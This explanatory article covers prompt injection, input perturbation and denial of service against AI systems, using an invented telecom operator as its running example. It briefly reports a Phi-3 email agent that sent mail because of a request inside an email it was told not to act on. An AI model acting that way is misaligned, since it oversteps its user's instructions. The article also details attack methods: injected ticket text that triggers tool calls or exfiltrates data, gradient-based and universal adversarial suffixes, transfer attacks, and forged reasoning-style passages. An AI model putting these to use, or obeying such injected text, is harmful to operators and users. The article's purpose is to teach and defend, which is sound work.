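# Prompt injection, input perturbation and denial of service against AI systems on networks

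## AI components on a network and three ways to attack them

Prompt injection, input perturbation and denial of service are three ways of attacking an AI system through its inputs. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that a language model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of its developer or user. In input perturbation, an attacker changes an input, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Denial of service makes a service slow, costly or unavailable to its legitimate users. An attacker can do all of this without breaking into the machine that runs the model, just by sending the model something to process. AI systems now process a lot of material from strangers, including email, web pages, support tickets, network traffic and log files.

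Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) divides the targets into two classes in its taxonomy of the field. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, and in early 2025 it still accounted for most industrial applications. Generative AI produces new content and includes the large language models behind chatbots. Perturbation and exhaustion threaten both classes, while prompt injection requires a model that follows instructions in ordinary language.

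### The parts of a deployed system

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it does everything else in an AI product. When a request arrives, that software assembles the context, which is everything the model reads before producing its next output: the developer's instructions (often called the system prompt), the user's request, any documents the software has fetched, and the results of earlier steps. The model receives the context as a single sequence of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, each usually a word or part of one.

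Some outputs contain a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something, such as send an email or query a database. The software executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. An agent is a language model connected to tools in this way that takes actions in several steps towards a user's goal. Its tools need credentials, such as a password, an access key or an account with certain rights, which limit what a misled agent can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, an injection that has little effect on an agent in a tight sandbox could lead to stolen data or unauthorised system changes if the same agent had broad access to files and stored credentials.

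The last part is the interface, which receives requests. An interface is exposed if anyone on the internet can reach it. Text also enters the context through documents and tool results, which may have been written by people who never had access to the interface.

A predictive classifier has fewer parts: a model, a step that turns raw data into numbers, a threshold, and an action taken when the output crosses the threshold. It has no natural-language instructions and makes no tool calls.

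### An example: a telecom operator

Take an invented telecom operator with AI in three places.

The company's traffic classifier receives a summary of each connection, such as its duration and the number and size of its packets, and outputs a score for how hostile the connection looks. A firewall blocks connections that score above a threshold. The operations agent reads trouble tickets and server logs to look for the cause of a fault, and can restart services through an account with the rights to do so. Only staff can log in to this agent. The third component is a chat assistant that answers questions about tariffs and outages through an exposed interface on the company's public website.

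Security engineers classify harm to such systems by whether it affects integrity, confidentiality or availability. Integrity means the system does what its owner intends, confidentiality means private information stays with those entitled to it, and availability means legitimate users get timely service. NIST uses the same division but calls confidentiality "privacy".

| Attack | Traffic classifier | Operations agent | Public chat | Property at risk |
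|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input perturbation | Hostile traffic scores as harmless | Altered spelling slips past a filter on tickets | Altered spelling slips past a filter on messages | Integrity |
| Prompt injection | Not applicable | Text in a ticket or log leads to a tool call | Typed text displaces the developer's instructions | Integrity and confidentiality, sometimes availability |
| Denial of service | A flood, or inputs that are slow to process, delays decisions | A pointless task ties up the agent | Numerous or very long requests raise cost and waiting time | Availability |

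Perturbation is the natural threat to the classifier because a trained model's decision can depend on small, otherwise unimportant differences in its input. An attacker might pad some packets or spread them over a longer time until the score falls below the threshold. The change need not be invisible, since people don't look at packets the way they look at photographs, but the traffic must still work. NIST describes two studies of attacks on network security classifiers. Both found that methods from continuous domains such as images do not carry over easily, because they produce examples that could not exist as real traffic. Attacking these classifiers is therefore harder than the image results suggest.

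Prompt injection can do the most harm through the operations agent. A customer can put text in a ticket, and a stranger can put text in a log by failing to log in under a made-up user name, if the server records user names. Either text ends up in the agent's context, where the model has no dependable way of telling it from staff instructions. The agent might then restart a healthy service, or exfiltrate data (send private data out of the system to an attacker) by copying customer details from a log into a ticket reply that the attacker can read. Injection can also damage availability. NIST's catalogue of techniques includes injected instructions to carry out a long task before answering, and injected statements that the model may not use a certain tool. Strangers' text reaches this agent even though it is internal. The Frontier Model Forum rates agents inside an organisation as less exposed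 to untrusted inputs than agents on public channels, which is surely right on average.

Denial of service is the most obvious risk for the chat, because every token uses the operator's computing time and anyone can request many of them. An attack can also affect security properties other than availability. If the operator has set the firewall to let traffic through whenever the classifier fails to respond in time, overloading the classifier lets hostile traffic in.

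### What an attacker knows and controls

NIST separates what an attacker knows about a system from what the attacker can do to it. This distinction is useful because two attackers with the same aim can differ greatly in both.

A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate which change to an input will move the output furthest. This is a strong assumption that researchers make largely to test a system against the worst case, but it is realistic when the operator runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and works through the same interface as ordinary users. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which measurements the traffic classifier uses but not its parameters.

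The most common form of control is query access: the attacker submits inputs and sees outputs. Some services return confidence scores, which the attacker can use to see whether a change is helping. Others return only the final label, so the attacker has to search for the boundary between labels. Even so, NIST reports that recent black-box techniques can evade classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. To make even fewer queries, an attacker can train a substitute model, work out the perturbation on it, and try that perturbation on the real target, since such perturbations often carry over from one model to another.

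Anyone on the internet can send queries to the telecom operator's chat. An outside attacker learns much less from the traffic classifier, because they see only whether the connection went through, not the score or label. Each failed attempt may also get an address blocked.

The attacker who seems weakest controls only a document that the model will read. NIST calls this resource control. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a document can reach a model. The attacker may put it on a web page for a search to retrieve, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. A user may copy it from a web page and paste it in without noticing what it contains. A short, innocuous document may also direct the model to fetch a longer text from elsewhere. The attacker often gets no reply, and so cannot tell whether the attempt worked unless the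 injected instruction makes the system send something out.

An attacker with little control over a system may still know a lot about it. If the operations agent runs on an open-weight model, someone who can only file a ticket can download the same model and revise the ticket until it works on that copy. The attacker would still have to guess the operator's instructions and tools, so success on the copy does not guarantee success against the agent, but it makes a far better starting point than an untested ticket.

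### Where the terms come from

The oldest of these attacks on machine learning targeted a network service. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of adversarial machine learning, places the field's first seminal work in 2004, when researchers showed how to get messages past linear spam filters. NIST traces the idea of evasion to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988. People more often give a date around 2014, because of work on neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choice. The changes were hardly perceptible, and many also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method that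 year.

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, after Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, would follow instructions hidden in text it was asked to translate. When the text told it to drop the translation and print a taunt, it printed the taunt, even if the prompt warned of such tricks. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, a flaw in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command and the database executes part of the input. In May of that year, a Twitter user had already written of a "prompt-injection attack", and the company Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection". Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar remedy in language models, but by April 2023 he had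 concluded that it was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with their current architecture.

Within days of prompt injection being named, Twitter users were attacking a recruitment start-up's bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. They got it to print nonsense, reveal its developer's instructions and threaten the president. These were direct injections, in which the attacker types instructions into the system's own input. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that an attacker places in content the system will read later, such as a web page, email or log line. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on their own test applications built around GPT-4. Indirect injection differs from direct injection in its route, but more importantly in that the person using the system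 is usually the victim rather than the attacker.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to defeat the model's own refusals, for example to get it to explain how to make a weapon. Many people use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, which Willison (2024) objected to in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By Willison's test, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. A person who types into a bare model may jailbreak it, but this is not injection because there is no developer's prompt to subvert.

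A customer who talks the telecom operator's chat into writing a recipe for napalm has jailbroken it, while a stranger whose ticket causes the agent to restart the billing server has injected a prompt. Restarting servers is part of the agent's job, so the stranger has no refusal to overcome, and the ticket need not contain anything that looks dangerous. Detectors are separate classifiers that look for injected instructions. One trained on examples of jailbreaking may therefore stop the request for napalm but pass Willison's example, a polite request to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address.

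Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap somewhat. Some products place their safety rules in the developer's instructions, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking tricks can help an injection get past a defence. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of attack by the primary user and adds a fourth aim, enabling misuse, to the three security properties. The vendor Pillar Security points out that two widely used catalogues, the 2025 list of language-model risks from the software security foundation OWASP and MITRE's ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A detection rate for "prompt injection" may therefore cover either attack or both, and readers need to know which to interpret it.

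### Kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why an attack is possible, and occasionally prove that no defence of a certain type will stop it, but neither theory nor laboratory experiments can show how often attackers try. Experiments measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of test scenarios) in which the attacker reaches the goal, for particular models in a particular set-up. NIST warns that such evaluations may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find. They may also test the wrong attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages about which a commercial phishing detector was uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Field measurements, such as searches of the web for injected text, count attempts without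 showing how many worked. An incident report establishes that an attack worked at least once outside the laboratory, but companies choose what to disclose, and the number of failed attempts is unknown. Results for defences depend heavily on whether researchers ran a static test, with a fixed set of attacks written in advance, or an adaptive test, in which the attacker revises the attacks after seeing how the target and its defence respond. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discusses an experiment in which adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Experts can consider costs and likely misuse that no one has measured, but to judge how often attacks succeed they mostly have the same incomplete records as everyone else.

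## Why a small change can flip a model's decision

Input perturbation works even on a linear classifier, one of the simplest models. The classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a score, and picks a label according to whether the score is above or below zero. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most e. To raise the score the most, the attacker adds e to features with positive weights and subtracts e from features with negative weights. Each change then raises the score, and the total increase is e times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

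Suppose a filter reads 1,000 features, with a mean absolute weight of 0.05, and rejects inputs with a negative score. If e is 0.02, the attacker can raise the score by 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1.0. An input that scored -0.5 now scores +0.5 and gets through, although each feature contributed only a tiny part of the shift. With ten features, the same attack would have raised the score by only 0.01.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument to explain why models with many inputs are so easy to mislead. They tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they let each pixel change by a quarter of the range from blank to ink, people could still read the digits, but the model's error rate rose to 99%.

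Random changes of the same size do much less harm because they mostly cancel out. If all the weights in the example have the same magnitude and a coin toss decides the sign of each change, the typical shift is about 0.03 instead of 1.0. A filter can therefore do well on noisy inputs and still fail against someone who knows its weights. The argument assumes the attacker can set every feature independently, which is roughly true of pixels but not of network traffic or radio signals.

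### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no single weight for each feature, since the effect of one feature depends on the others. But anyone who has the network's parameters can calculate its gradient at a given input. The gradient has one entry per feature, and each entry tells how fast the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) would rise if that feature increased slightly. In the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker treats these entries as if they were the weights of a linear model:

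altered input = x + e × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Altering an image this way takes a single calculation. On handwritten digits, a maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation and found it wrong, although success on this scale seems to support the explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output is exactly linear. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. In the tests they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The explanation may still be useful for deep networks, because a network could be roughly linear across many small regions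 with similar slopes. But the result means that one step along the gradient only approximates the worst change.

Projected gradient descent improves on it by taking many small steps. The attacker starts from a random point within the allowed range, moves each feature slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and recalculates the gradient at the new point. Whenever a feature moves further than e from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This remains unproven, and the experiment can't rule out a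 rare change with a much higher loss that the search missed.

### Attacks without the model's weights

An attacker who can't calculate the target's gradient can use a substitute model's gradient instead. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes such an attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The attackers trained the substitute on labels that the target returned.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) suggests that this works because the gradients of the two models tend to have the same sign on the features that matter. In the linear example, if the substitute gives the right sign for 80% of the features and the weights are equal in size, the attacker still shifts the score by 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6, enough to move it from -0.5 to +0.1.

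Attacks also transfer to recent commercial models that accept images as well as text. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports success on an average of 77.1% of images across ten frontier models. On six of those models, the average success rate was 47.7% when each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, could change by up to 8, and 81.4% when it could change by up to 16.

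The other option is to query the target repeatedly. If the service returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. *Square Attack* (2019) takes a simpler approach, trying random changes and keeping the ones that help. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), powerful attacks need only dozens of queries when the service returns scores, but thousands when it returns only labels. Hiding the scores therefore forces the attacker to send more queries but doesn't prevent the attack.

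Long searches are also easier to notice. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that nearly all the queries in such an attack are slight variations on one input, a pattern defenders can look for. An attacker probing the telecom operator's traffic classifier would have to send many similar connections. Transfer avoids this problem because the attacker can do most of the work on a private copy.

### Text has no small steps

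An attacker can add 0.02 to a pixel value and get another valid pixel value, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker on text has to replace, insert or delete whole tokens. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the attacker needs a way to tell which changes are promising.

A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, and it has a gradient with respect to those numbers. Greedy coordinate gradient, a method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses this gradient to get past a model's refusals. The attacker appends a string of tokens, the suffix, to a request and searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer with agreement. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement in the suffix would help. The attacker uses these estimates to shortlist replacements, runs the model on the candidates, keeps the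 one that works best, and repeats. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains that the gradient need not be exact, because it serves only to choose the candidates. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) traces the idea behind the method to triggers that Wallace and colleagues built for language-processing models in 2019.

The attacker can also optimise one suffix over many texts. Such a universal suffix may work on texts not used in the search. *FlipJev* (2026) tested this without gradients, on a model that reads a document and returns a decision. For each of nine data sets, a search limited to 5,000 candidates produced one suffix. These suffixes changed the decision on 114 of 264 new documents (43%), while a neutral note of the same kind changed none. None of the suffixes contained an instruction to output a particular label, which distinguishes the attack from an ordinary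 prompt injection. The distinction is not sharp, however, because one successful suffix, used on records of agents' actions, took the form of a reviewer's note stating a verdict.

A universal suffix is particularly useful to an attacker who can submit only one document to the real target. Finding the suffix takes thousands of queries, but the attacker can then add it to a new document without any further queries.

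### Adversarial training

The best-established defence is to train the model on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed attacked digits into the training data and reduced the error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained instead on digits with random changes of the same size still got 86.2% of the attacked digits wrong.

Mądry and colleagues expressed the aim as a min-max problem:

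minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over d in S of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, and L for the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those that move no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change d in S that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem, the developer looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low.

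For each batch of training examples, the software runs projected gradient descent against the current model to find changes that increase the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such adjustments reduce the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but the loss fell steadily in the experiments.

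The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method and large changes, their networks learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The model also has to be large, because it must separate whole neighbourhoods of inputs instead of single points. Small networks learned only to assign every input the same label.

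The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On unaltered images, accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under the strongest attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The network did better against attackers who didn't have its parameters. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy of the robust network, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training.

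Developers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. *SORA* (2026) describes a widely used variant called TRADES, which adds the loss on the unaltered input to a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the unaltered and altered inputs. Increasing the penalty's weight makes the model more robust but lowers its ordinary accuracy.

The computing that adversarial training requires is another obstacle, because every training step includes an attack. According to *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the increase is often five to ten times. The method can also be applied to text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that repeated rounds brought the attack success rate below 5% for models of every size tested. Developers also use adversarial training against prompt injection.

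A low error rate after adversarial training shows only that the attacks tried did not find a damaging change within S. A better search may still find one, and the result does not cover changes outside S. Many other defences that seemed to work later failed against stronger attacks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces this uncertainty with a proof about a limited set of changes. It can use any classifier, which is then called the base classifier. To classify an input, the software adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation s to every feature and records the label the base classifier gives the noisy input. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most frequent label.

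Let pA be the probability of the most frequent label under this noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation smaller than the following radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer:

R = (s/2) × (F(pA) - F(pB))

F is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so F(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. In the theorem, a perturbation's size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then F(pA) is about 1.28 and F(pB) is about -1.28, so R is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

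The perturbation in the linear example, 1,000 changes of 0.02 each, has a length of about 0.63, so this certificate would just cover it. But the filter in that example would not qualify for a certificate that large. If all its weights have a magnitude of 0.05, noise with s = 0.5 leaves its label unchanged only about 74% of the time, and R is about 0.32, which is exactly the distance from the input to the nearest point where the label flips. Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier's decisions, so it can't make one more robust. With a neural network, developers train the base classifier on noisy inputs so that its answers stay stable under noise.

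To prove the theorem, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst base classifier consistent with the two probabilities. With two labels, this is a linear classifier with a boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the input a distance d towards this boundary reduces the probability of the original label, but the label stays the same as long as d is smaller than s × F(pA). This limit equals R, because F(pB) equals -F(pA) when there are two labels. No one can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, because a larger perturbation would flip this base classifier's answer.

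In practice, pA has to be estimated. For each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, accepting a 0.1% risk of a wrong certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was right, with a certificate for radius 0.5, on 49% of ImageNet images. Its accuracy without any attack was 67%. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%, because the larger radius required more noise, which hid more of the picture.

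### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a certified answer can still be wrong. The radius is also small by everyday standards. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each, or a single one from black to white. The cropping and masking that Apruzzese and colleagues found on real phishing pages would usually far exceed the radius.

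*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian noise yields only a round region of safe inputs, and that researchers have developed other kinds of noise for regions of other shapes. Some versions handle geometric changes such as rotation, and *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adapts the method to network traffic. Each version covers only the changes its designers specified. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that smoothing is a method for classifiers, so it doesn't directly certify an agent's free text or a sequence of tool calls.

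*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and offers a method with absolute guarantees for models with billions of parameters. For most operators, changes outside the radius are probably the bigger worry. Smoothing also has an availability weakness, because the classifier returns no answer when no label is clearly ahead. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause this often with a perturbation slightly smaller than the one needed to change the answer. The operator then has to decide what to do with those inputs.

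### Robust accuracy and its price in 2026

Researchers usually measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a standard set of strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the leading public ranking with ordinarily trained models. The table gives the most robust model on each of three image collections.

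| Image collection | Largest change per colour value | Most robust model, attacked | Same model, not attacked | Best ordinary model, not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, and later work has not obviously overtaken it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues chose four high-performing robust ImageNet models for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), published in November, and the best had a robust accuracy of 62.3%.

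The last two columns overstate how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because they compare different kinds of network. When Bunzel matched each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design, the average loss in accuracy was 8.5 percentage points. This is the most reliable of the comparisons because all the ImageNet matches were direct, while about half of the matches across all the collections were approximate. But the ordinary ImageNet models were trained with an older recipe, and better training would probably have widened the gap.

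More data and computing power may reduce the accuracy that models lose on unaltered images when they are trained to resist attacks. Wang and colleagues used adversarial training from the start on a web-scale collection of images and captions, instead of adding it to a finished model. Their model scored 74.8% on ImageNet without an attack and 60.0% under one with changes of up to 4/255, while OpenAI's comparable CLIP model scored 76.6% and 0%. The loss of less than two points is encouraging, but the robust model was larger and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The robust model also did much worse than CLIP on unusually hard natural images (46.1% against 77.5%) and better on sketches.

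Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two arguments that it is. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness can conflict for certain distributions of data. Ilyas and colleagues argued that models rely on features that predict the label but that a small change can destroy, so a model that ignores them loses useful information. *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites theoretical work that casts doubt on any general conflict. The ranking can't settle this, because a persistent gap might equally reflect poor training methods.

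Scale alone is unlikely to bring robust accuracy to 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and fitted curves to the results, and the curves level off near 90%. People also scored only about 90% on the attacked images in a small test, because roughly one image in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fitted. Matching human performance would take a model about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time. A robust accuracy of 75% is therefore closer to the practical ceiling than it looks, and part of the remaining gap comes from a flaw in how researchers define the attack.

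A model that reached this ceiling might still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while the four robust models used to generate the pictures did no better than chance. The test was biased against these four models because the pictures were designed to make them disagree. But 17 other robust models agreed with individual participants only 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

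## Why language models obey text they were only meant to read

A language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on in the same form, so an attacker who injects a prompt can often just write down what they want done, rather than search for a change that the model handles badly, as they must when perturbing an input.

### From ticket to tool call

Suppose a customer of the telecom operator files a ticket about a slow connection and adds a paragraph, phrased like a staff note, asking for a restart of the billing server. The web form correctly stores the whole ticket as text. Later, an engineer asks the operations agent to find the cause of the day's faults. The software fetches the ticket and places it in the context after the developer's instructions and the engineer's request.

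The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is, given everything in the context. Without the extra paragraph, the most likely output might be a request for another log, but the paragraph may make a tool call that restarts the billing server more likely. If the model produces that call, the surrounding software receives a well-formed request for a tool the agent is allowed to use, with no record of which passage in the context led to it. The software runs the restart through the agent's account, and the billing system accepts the command after checking that the account has the necessary rights.

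The customer never had permission to restart anything. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without certain rights can get it to use its own rights on their behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes the same weakness in a bug-fixing agent, whose software joins the developer's prompt to the text of a bug report.

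The failure doesn't require an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email client built on Microsoft's Phi-3 model. The model was told to summarise emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email asked its human recipient to confirm receipt, and the model called the tool for sending email.

### One sequence with learned markers

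Before the model runs, software turns the conversation into a single sequence of tokens using a fixed format called the chat template. The template puts markers around each message and labels its role, for example as the user's message or a tool's result. In modern systems these markers are special tokens that only the software can insert. If an attacker types a marker's characters into a ticket, the software converts them into ordinary text tokens, so the attacker can imitate a marker but not insert a real one.

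The input therefore records the true source of every passage. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model could recover it with a simple rule, by going back to the most recent special token and reading the role label that follows. A transformer (the type of network behind these models) could carry out this rule with just two layers.

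Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. However, a model can get nearly all of the training examples right without learning the hierarchy. In ordinary training conversations, users' messages also sound like requests and tool results look like data, so the model can rely on style or layout instead. This becomes apparent only when an attacker makes the cues disagree, for example by making a tool result sound like a user's request.

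As Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *ASIDE*, an ordinary language model starts from the same list of numbers for a given token whether it came from the developer or a stranger. So the model has to work out from the context whether to act on the token or merely process it.

### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot, and supplies the user's text separately as the value for that slot. The database determines what the command will do without using the value. If someone types a database command into the name field, the database stores it as a name. This protection doesn't depend on what the text contains, or on anyone having seen a similar attack before.

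Special tokens separate commands from data much as a database does, but only until the model starts processing them. A database handles commands and values separately, while a language model passes all its tokens through the same layers. The command is never fixed before the data arrives, and how much a ticket influences the next output depends on the model's parameters.

A database can store a name without interpreting it, but a ticket is useful to the operations agent only if its meaning affects what the agent does next.

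### A formal definition

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define the attack in terms of two tasks. The user wants the target task, which consists of an instruction s and data x. The application joins them and returns f(s ⊕ x), where f is the model and ⊕ means joining two texts. The attacker chooses an injected task with its own instruction s′ and data x′, and replaces x with

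x̃ = A(x, s′, x′)

Here A is the attacker's method of composing the altered data. It may append the injected task directly or first add text suggesting that the target task is finished. The attacker cannot change s, but the attack succeeds if f(s ⊕ x̃) accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

In the telecom example, s is the request to diagnose faults, x is the legitimate part of the ticket, and s′ is the request for a restart. But the words "instead of" fit a spam filter or a translator better than an agent. An agent may diagnose the fault correctly and also restart the billing server, which the operator would surely count as a successful attack.

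### Measuring separation

Zverev and colleagues measure how differently a model behaves when the same instruction appears among its orders and among its data:

separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

In this formula, s is the task, d the data, x an unrelated extra instruction, and g the model's distribution of outputs. D measures how far apart two distributions are. A model that treats x identically in both places scores zero.

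Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, so the researchers built SEP, a set of 9,160 tests in which the extra instruction has a one-word answer that would rarely appear otherwise. In one test, the model has to judge the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the text ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question. The practical score counts only the cases in which the model answers the question when it is placed among the instructions. The score is the share of those cases in which the model does not answer when the question is in the data.

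Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Within a family, more capable models tended to score lower, perhaps because they could do both tasks at once. The test was somewhat unfair because the data was in a user's message, and developers train models to answer users. Telling the models which part was data raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had helped write the tests. The average for the seven open-weight models rose only from 37.5% to 52.6%.

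Fine-tuning brought that average to 95.5%, but it also reduced how often the seven models carried out the extra instructions when these were legitimate, from 67.8% to 50.0%. More recent training seems to involve a smaller trade-off. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports models that followed 11.8% to 13.9% of the instructions placed in SEP's data, roughly a fivefold improvement, while still giving a substantive response more than 94% of the time. SEP's extra instructions are harmless and undisguised, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models would resist a determined attacker.

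### Which cues models rely on

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied four open-weight models using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained the probes to tell which label was present. Because the passages were the same, the probes could only learn the effect of the label. The researchers then relabelled real users' messages as tool results. The probes still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and the tool role never more than 20%. Text that sounded like a user therefore had much the same effect on the models' internal activity as text labelled as a user's.

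This confusion also predicted successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the command stayed the same and only the text around it varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group that the probe rated least user-like and 70% in the group it rated most user-like. This is a correlation, and the surrounding text might have influenced the agent in other ways. A second experiment is better evidence of cause. Attacks that used forged passages in the style of a model's own reasoning succeeded in 61% of attempts. When another model rephrased the passages to keep the argument but remove the style, the rate fell to 10%.

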